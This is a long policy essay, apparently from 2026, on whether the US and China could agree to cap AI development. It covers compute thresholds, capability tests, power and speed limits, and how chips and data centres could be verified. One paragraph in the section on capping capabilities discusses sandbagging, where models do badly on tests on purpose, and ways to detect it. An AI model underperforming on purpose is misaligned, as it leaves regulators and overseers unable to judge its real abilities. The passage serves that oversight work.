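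Amodei set out four levels of ambition for the agreements with authoritarian governments, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The least ambitious is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the other three: safety tests before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because compliance would be hard to check.

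Within two days, rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, has dismissed the risks as overblown.

Donald Trump refused a general limit on American AI progress, though his government kept the power to act against particular models. On 13 September he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He also allowed that the country could have some guardrails, according to etnet's *中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026). A day later he wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president, and he called fears about AI a hoax. Yet in June his government had used export control law to ban two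 of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards, as Garekar notes.

China's reaction was less clear. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response both to the calls for a slowdown and to Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. But Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) reports that the day before, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called for a "safety barrier" around AI and more supervision of computing infrastructure and military uses. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders'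 Warnings* (2026) reports that on 15 September Guo also asked for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", with the United Nations in the main role.

*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that both leaders rejected a slowdown, but the evidence is much better for Trump than for Xi. Guo's reported remarks do not mention a cap. The proposal had come from the head of an American company and the US government opposed it, so Beijing had no offer from Washington to accept or decline. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. The two countries had not yet agreed on which models to test, how to test them or what role governments should have.

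The immediate results contained no cap. When Trump and Xi met later in September, the United States and China set up a hotline for AI incidents. On 29 September, six technology executives, including Amodei, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its terms as internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the bargain as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

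By November, Amodei had put more effort into American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who would gain from a cap?

Any cap either preserves the American lead over Chinese models or gives it up, so one of the two governments has a reason to object either way. Suppose the lead is seven months. If both countries stop where they are, China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree on a ceiling at the level of today's best American model, Chinese companies can reach it in about seven months, which ends the American lead. If both advance at half their former speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs 14 months to reach today's American level.

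The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would mostly preserve the leading country's advantage. It would forbid new training runs on the scale of recent ones but let everyone go on using existing models. The country with the best models at signing would keep them, and its rival could not train models to match them. An equal seat on the Executive Council would give China something in return, though perhaps not enough.

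To the country that is behind, a cap of this kind looks a lot like containment. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. The state-run Global Times (2026) went further, citing Chinese experts who saw Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's rejection of it as parts of the same effort to hold China back. Since the experts made the same charge against opposite policies, it is weak evidence about either. But they had a better case against Amodei, because he did promise that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

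Some people at home also distrusted the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It doubts that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, who used to run Trump's AI policy, suspected regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain rules that hold back newer ones. He added that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission and had a selfish reason to, because a cyberattack by their products could expose them to huge claims for damages. Trump was suspicious for the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.

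Trump and Sacks can hardly both be right about what the rules would do to the companies. The support from rivals is some evidence that Amodei was not just protecting Anthropic, since a company that is behind gains nothing from freezing the current ranking. It is weaker evidence against Sacks, because all of these companies are established and could benefit from rules that kept newcomers out. The companies might also be both self-interested and right about the danger. Their motives matter mainly because they hold most of the evidence about frontier models, and a government that distrusts them has few other sources. Outside evaluators with real access could help provide that evidence, even if no slowdown followed.

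Voters would also know to blame a president who signed a cap if China then pulled ahead, while a president who let the race continue could blame a company or China for an accident. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that hurried regulation could hand China an advantage, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. A leader who has said this in public will find it hard to sign anything that might let China catch up.

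There was also pressure to act. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, demanded immediate action, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on self-improving AI. With midterm elections weeks away and voters turning against data centres, inaction also carried a political risk. It is much harder to tell whether Xi faces similar pressure, because he does not answer to voters and Chinese officials rarely argue about such things in public.

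### A deal with China and chip controls on China

Amodei's plan calls for China to cooperate on slowing AI down and for the United States to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The plan also includes measures against distillation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the lead over it.

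The two requests are consistent from an American point of view. A country with a lead can use that time to be cautious, and a two-year lead would allow a longer pause than a seven-month one. Amodei did not want China to speed up while America slowed down, and without a reliable way to check what Chinese laboratories are doing, chip controls are a substitute for trust. Anthropic also supported chip controls well before it supported a slowdown. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called chips the most important ingredient in AI and argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead.

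It is less clear why China would agree. According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years could make room for both sides to negotiate limits later. But a larger lead would make an agreement less necessary for the United States. It could slow down on its own and might lose interest in a bargain, like the leader in Stafford and Trager's model. If the Chinese government expected this, it would try to catch up before negotiations began.

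The timing is also a problem, because Amodei fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months, while the lead that would make room for limits takes years to build. American companies are supposed to pace themselves in the meantime. That might work for a while if ChinaTalk is right that an American slowdown would slow China too. But the United States would still rely for several years on a slowdown that China had not agreed to.

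The New Indian Express makes a related criticism using the race model by Roussel and colleagues. Amodei assumes that if the leader pauses, the laggard will sprint to overtake it, and he wants export controls to remove that opportunity. In the newspaper's reading of the model, greater fear of a catastrophe would stop the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply would not. Yet Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The criticism of his emphasis is fair, though the gap between the two sides is also an input to the model, and chip controls may affect that gap.

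In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members impose export controls mainly on countries outside the agreement, and a country that joins can get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. China would therefore escape the controls by signing. Amodei offers no such exchange, and in November still wanted talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Washington could offer China chips in monitored data centres in return for a speed limit, but it would have to accept that China could do more harm with those extra chips if the agreement collapsed.

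Amodei's language may have made agreement harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledged that the study did not cover political leaders. Governments have negotiated with enemies they insulted, so the chip controls are probably the more serious obstacle.

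The lower levels of Amodei's plan avoid most of this difficulty. Neither country would lose its place in the race by promising not to help anyone make biological weapons with AI, and both would suffer from an epidemic. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which criticizes an earlier proposal by Amodei, argues more generally that a pathogen or a loss of control would not stop at a coalition's borders. The higher the level, the more its limits affect who is ahead, and the harder it is to separate shared dangers from the competition.

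### Would a cap be wise?

Some objections would apply even if China signed a cap and kept to it. The most basic is that people would lose the benefits of better models, and nobody can identify in advance who would be harmed by the delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes of a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

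Whether delaying AI would save lives depends heavily on the size of the extinction risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if better AI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to lower it by 15 points, which is more than the whole 10% risk that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. If AI would prevent one death in ten, a reduction of 1.5 points would be enough for the 20-year halt. The calculation leaves out future generations, which are a strong reason for caution. It also assumes that the cap works. If one side secretly built a dangerous system, the delay might not lower the risk at all.

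How researchers would use a pause matters as much as how long it lasts. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that a year or two could be very useful now that models are capable enough to study. The same argument counts against a long halt at today's level, since researchers might learn all they could from existing models and still not know how a more capable one would behave. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody should build the more capable one to find out, because they think current training methods are very prone to producing systems with the wrong goals. Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This disagreement about alignment, which diplomats cannot settle, is the main reason the two proposals differ so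 much.

A cap would also give governments a great deal of power. Under the strict draft, two states would lead a coalition that could decide which AI research the rest of the world could do, interview scientists, and act against countries that refused to join. Someone who fears that AI will concentrate power might object to the cap for the same reason. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions as narrow as possible and admit more countries over time. Those are sensible protections, but members would have to trust the two strongest states to respect them for decades. A speed limit in national law would require far fewer of these powers, but it would do nothing about developers in other countries.

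Ending a cap could also be dangerous. If factories keep making chips while the cap is in force, the world will accumulate compute that nobody is allowed to use for larger models. When the agreement expires or a member withdraws, companies could use all of it at once, and capabilities might jump further in a few months than they would have in years of steady progress. A cap that rises on a schedule would reduce this danger, but the parties could argue over the increases every year.

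Sacks's advice that companies worried about their own models should slow down is partly right. OpenAI did pause part of its work, and Anthropic admitted outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Both could take these steps because they could still compete. But a company that held back its best model for a year would lose customers to rivals, and the danger would remain because those rivals would build similar models anyway. Companies can therefore take precautions on their own when doing so leaves them competitive, but a slowdown long enough to matter needs some assurance that others will slow down too.

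The employees who signed the July statement asked for less than either Amodei or Scher and colleagues. If governments developed the tools for a slowdown, little would be lost if the danger proved small, and time would be saved if it proved large. Opponents of a cap can reasonably reply that a government is more likely to slow AI development once it has the tools to do so. Even so, governments that disagree about the risk could all work on these tools, and they could put off the question of who would stay ahead until they know what they could limit and check.

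## What would a cap measure?

Even if the United States and China both wanted a cap and had agreed on who would stay ahead under it, they would still have to define what it limits. Governments worry about what a model can do, but no one can know that for certain before training it. Most drafts therefore limit the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to measure.

### Counting operations

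For most language models, training compute in FLOP is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The factor is six because, for each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct the model.

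Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so a regulator could ask for the result in advance. But the formula can be disputed, because it doesn't settle which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, counting the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25. The first figure is closer to the computation the chips performed. A treaty would have to specify the first method, because the European Union's threshold lies between the two figures.

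### Thresholds in law and in proposals

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes a "systemic risk"; developers must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26 | Developers had to report to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must publish safety information; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
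| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| PauseAI's proposal | 10^25 | Safety tests decide whether work may continue |
| Miotti and Wasil's proposals | 10^21 and 10^24 | Regulation above the first; only a multinational consortium may train above the second |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 | Only a joint international laboratory may train above the first; nobody may above the second |
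| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring above the first; prohibition above the second |

None of the laws sets a ceiling. A company that crosses 10^26 FLOP in California has more paperwork to do, but it may then train a model ten times larger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews most of the proposals in the table, describes such thresholds as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. A filter can misjudge some models without doing much harm, but a ceiling has to be right about all of them because it bans safe models above it and allows dangerous ones below it.

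The treaty drafts also set much lower thresholds than the laws. Llama 3.1 falls under the EU's duties but would not have been covered by the American order, and both Bilge's draft and the one by Scher and colleagues would have prohibited it. Even supporters of a ceiling differ by a factor of 25 on where to set it.

### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls threefold a year, then after three years a developer needs only one twenty-seventh as much, and a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what takes 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP today. An unchanged cap would then permit models that its drafters meant to forbid.

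A threefold fall is close to an older estimate that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The current best guess, from Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is a fall of about tenfold a year when later stages of training are also counted, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

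| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^25 cap permits after three years, in today's FLOP | Where the cap would have to be by then to forbid the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^22 |
| 50 times | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^19 |

By Ho's best guess, a compute cap would have to fall within three years to a level that 16 H100 chips could reach in a week to keep limiting the same AI capabilities. At the top of Ho's range, a single chip could reach the cap in a day. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that if algorithms keep improving, governments will eventually be unable to control AI through compute.

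The range is so wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, benchmarks stop being useful once models master them, and some methods fit a line through only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives direct estimates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median around 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. This catch-up rate is probably more relevant to a cap, which has to stop a second developer from using less compute to do what a first has already done. But catching up is easier with a stronger model to learn from. If a cap held, developers could catch up with the best existing models but would have no stronger ones to copy.

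A cap may also slow the decay. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, both of which help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, transformers trained 6 times more efficiently than the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficiently at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency depends on scale in this way, developers barred from scaling up will miss part of the gain. They would also have less compute for experiments, which researchers need to find better algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

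I doubt that this would be enough to keep a fixed cap meaningful.

Those experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any cap in the table. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore includes a research ban, and inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods.

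### Compute that the count leaves out

A model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute while it runs. No existing legal threshold counts the compute a model uses while running.

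A developer that uses less compute for training needs more for each answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a trade-off in which 10 to 100 times more training cuts the compute for each answer about tenfold. If the same trade-off holds in reverse, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute needs 10 to 100 times more compute for each answer. A company could hardly afford that for a billion users, but an intelligence agency could for one important problem. A cap on training might therefore restrain commercial AI more than the military uses that rivals fear most.

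*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and running-time compute. With equal weights, using a hundred times less compute for training and a hundred times more per answer would leave the sum unchanged. But users keep deciding how long to run a model after its developer has trained it, so a cap on the sum would have to limit use as well. Barnett sees less of a problem if dangerous results take a great deal of running-time compute, because only large clusters could then produce them, and a strict treaty would already monitor those clusters.

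Post-training can also make a model stronger than one trained with more compute. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A cap set between the two would have forbidden the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. California's law partly addresses this by counting later training towards its threshold, which works when post-training uses a lot of compute. But fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a developer could add a dangerous skill without noticeably changing the total.

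In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, so much of the training compute goes into somebody else's model. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but then it would need a rule for models that learn from web pages full of AI-written text. If it left out the teacher's compute, developers could use one large model trained before the cap to produce any number of small, legal ones. The United States and China already quarrel over distillation, so they are unlikely to agree easily on how to count it.

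Open-weight release causes a similar problem over a longer time. One developer could train a model to just below the cap and publish it, then a second could enlarge it and train it further, and both would have obeyed a limit on single runs. A limit on the total would require a record of everything done to the model since its first training, and people who download a model have no reason to keep one. The cap also comes too late for a dangerous model that is already public, because a few chips are enough to run it, as Barnett notes.

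### Capping what models can do

A cap could instead name the abilities that governments fear and forbid models that have them. Better algorithms would not make this cap outdated, and it would allow harmless models of any size.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) combines the two approaches. According to the summary in The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model based on the results. Because compute would only decide which models to test, an outdated threshold would do less damage than in a pure compute cap, though a dangerous model below it would still escape testing.

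The tests are a weak basis for a cap. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers word a question can change the result considerably, and that Britain's AI institute does not think tests can certify a system as safe. They also recount an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be of little use to a beginner. Such tests can therefore clear weak models, but they are much less useful for judging whether strong models are dangerous, and strong models are the ones a cap is meant to limit.

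Righetti proposes designing tests that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts get further towards a biological weapon. Such a trial could take months, and the developer might have a newer model by then. Righetti also assumes that governments have to show that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that it is safe. This choice matters between rivals because the evidence will often be unclear, and whoever carries the burden of proof will then lose.

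An index that combines many tests would give negotiators a single number, but they would have to choose the tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A cap of 165 on the general index would have stopped OpenAI's model and allowed Anthropic's, and the same cap on the software index would have done the opposite. Each government would presumably favour tests on which its own companies' models scored well below the cap.

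The index is also imprecise compared with the gap it would have to measure. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024, so a Chinese lag of seven months corresponds to about 8 points. The 90% confidence intervals for several leading models from 2024 and 2025 are 3 to 5 points wide.

Companies would have a reason to make models do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation, suggests training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and reviewing the company's research for signs of cheating. That might work for a national regulator with access to the company, but a foreign government would have to ask its rival for that access. A test also can't find a dangerous ability until someone has built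 a model that has it.

Legal definitions of advanced AI are far from settled in the United States. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Trump's order of 29 September told officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, but the order uses the term as a new name for AI in general. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the voluntary accord signed that day does not specify a single testing method. If the United States has not settled on tests or definitions at home, it has little to offer China as a common standard.

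### Capping power or speed

Electricity is a much cruder measure. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that self-improving AI will need huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly, and that data centres of this size are visible from space.

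But one gigawatt would power about a million H100s, based on the estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that 10 megawatts is equivalent to about 10,000. At full speed, those chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day. A limit on new sites would still let companies train very large models at existing ones, and newer chips would do more with the same electricity. The limit would also restrict data centres used to answer ordinary users' questions. China would probably object first to the starting point, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and a freeze on additions would preserve their lead.

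A speed limit would let models improve, but more slowly. Amodei has called for limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", a phrase that does not specify what would be measured. Governments could try to halve the rise in Epoch AI's index to 7 points a year, but the uncertainty in a single score is at least about half that amount. Measuring progress inside a company is no easier. According to Globaia, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

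Waiting periods avoid some of this, because a date is easier to check than a rate. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's November outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The AI Futures Project suggests that, for AI research, companies be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research and would slow progress more if AI contributed a lot, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept it too. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research and when a continually updated model has finished training.

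A waiting period would also have to apply to both the United States and China. If only American companies obeyed the nine-month rule, and Chinese models were seven months behind, Chinese researchers could soon be using better AI than American researchers.

The AI Futures Project considers two other limits. The first would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. But a company that doubled its total compute could also double the amount it spent on making models more capable. Under the second, independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, with a legal maximum of perhaps 1% a month. The AI Futures Project prefers this limit in principle because it comes closest to the purpose of a cap, but it also depends most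 on judgment. American and Chinese assessors would have to agree on the probability of something that has never happened, knowing that a higher estimate for one country's companies would help the other's.

### Who would change the number

Any compute cap loses its meaning over time, so someone has to revise it. Scholefield and colleagues find that the EU leaves this to its AI Office and that the 2023 American order left it to the Secretary of Commerce. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties to a treaty meet in Geneva at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revision every couple of months.

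Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year, according to figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If that trend continued, a regulator who wants to catch only the largest models would have to raise the threshold about 70-fold in three years. A negotiator who wants to keep forbidding the same abilities would have to lower it over the same three years, by a factor of 27 if the compute needed for those abilities falls threefold a year, or by a factor of 1,000 if it falls tenfold. If an agreement did not state its purpose, both could claim to uphold it.

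Even if the parties agreed on the cap's purpose, they would also have to agree on how fast AI methods are becoming more efficient. After one year, an official who believes that the compute needed for a given capability halves annually would lower a 10^25 cap to 5 × 10^24, while one who believes it falls fiftyfold would lower the cap to 2 × 10^23. The companies have the best evidence, because they know how much compute their newest methods save. To prove that the cap should fall, a government might have to reveal how efficient its own laboratories are, which is among the things a rival would most like to know. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in weapons inspections, but here it arises before any inspector has visited a site.

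A revision would also affect the two sides differently. A lower compute cap restricts the country with more chips more than the country that gets more out of each chip. If every change needed both governments' consent, either one could keep an outdated cap that favored it by refusing to agree.

One way round the veto is to write the decline into the treaty. For example, the cap could fall threefold every year unless both governments voted to stop it, so neither could block the decline alone. The parties would have to agree on a rate at the start, when neither knows whom it will favour. That might be easier than negotiating a new number every year, when it is already clear who would gain and who would lose. But if the true rate turned out to be tenfold, the cap would be about 37 times too high after three years.

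## Could each side check that the other complies?

A training cap would do little if neither side could tell when the other broke it, and today neither could tell reliably. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They expect rules about AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

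Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a cap, and each has declared its large data centres and what it runs in them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides checking compliance into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the declared work, that this work obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. A state that wants to cheat only has to get past the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if a secret one is easy to run.

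### Counting chips

Chips are easier to account for than anything else that goes into AI. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up hardly any space. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods controlled by nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

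Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to fake, and inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample. Sampling works well against large diversions. If a country has declared a million chips and 1% are missing, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 0.1% are missing, they need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance. But that 0.1% is still 1,000 chips, and 1,000 H100s running at full speed could reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about 12 days.

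The count would miss chips that left the factory before it started, including smuggled ones, whose owners have no reason to report them. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for these through supply records, compulsory reporting, power data and challenge inspections, in which one side can demand to visit a suspect site. Harack and colleagues add that the best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a strict agreement might have to cover those too. China would also have to let outsiders check the output of its own chip factories.

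None of this needs new science. The difficulty is the large and growing number of chips already in use. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Governments can search for data centres from space without asking anyone's permission. Satellite photographs show the buildings, infrared images show the heat they give off, and a large new power supply is hard to hide.

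How well satellite monitoring works depends on the size of the site. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP and about 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. A state could hardly hide a site that large. But 1,000 H100s need only about one megawatt, less than many factories use. Satellites could therefore help to police a cap near or above the frontier, but would do little against a small secret cluster that broke a much lower one.

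Katzke and Futerman count on a superintelligence project being large enough to detect. But Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods, because a determined state can disguise a building. But disguising one usually requires specialised contractors and means more people know the secret. Satellite surveillance is probably the most mature method, but it cannot show what the chips in a building are doing.

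### Inside the building

Inspectors on site could compare the chips' identifiers with the declaration. They could also compare the site's power use with what the declared chips should draw, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls power accounting. If 10,000 declared H100s should draw about 10 megawatts and the site draws 12, there may be 2,000 undeclared chips.

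Some of the other tools come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its inspectors visit facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms, and they install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one to see what they could contribute to checks on AI.

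States could start such visits fairly quickly if they agreed to them. The visits would establish which chips are where, but a hall of legal chips looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors could also learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as details of a site's security systems and weaknesses in its hardware.

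### Confirming what the chips computed

A training cap depends most on this step, which is also the least mature. The most precise method would use the chips to keep the records. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could produce a digitally signed certificate for every job, recording which code and data went into which model, and inspectors could add up the certificates. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

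The inspected state holds the chips and can spend years looking for a way around the safeguards. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work also warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

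Separate monitoring devices avoid part of this problem, because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to chips already in use. A network tap, for example, would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, so inspectors could check whether it fits the declared job. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are less hopeful, because manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment around the chips to capture all the traffic, and close monitoring could take millions of devices. Taps that capture only part of the traffic would be easier to install but would provide weaker evidence. Harack and colleagues also say the cost and time of a large-scale rollout are unknown, so several months is probably realistic only for the simplest devices.

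Inspectors could also check that the declared training took place by repeating parts of it. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds. Inspectors would pick a few stretches between saved copies at random, run the declared code and data from the earlier copy on chips they trust, and see whether they get roughly the next copy. To check for undeclared work, they would compare the total declared computation with an estimate, based on power sensors, of how much the chips did.

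The sensors' margin of error limits this method. At full speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the sensors are accurate to within 5%, up to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP could go unnoticed, which is above the strict draft's ceiling. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to check at that site. At a site with a million chips, however, the same 5% error would be enough to hide a run above that cap.

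Baker and colleagues designed their methods for AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running at full speed for two months do about 10^25 FLOP, ten times what Scher and colleagues would allow. States could therefore probably verify a high cap years before a low one, which is a problem for people who think only a low cap would be safe.

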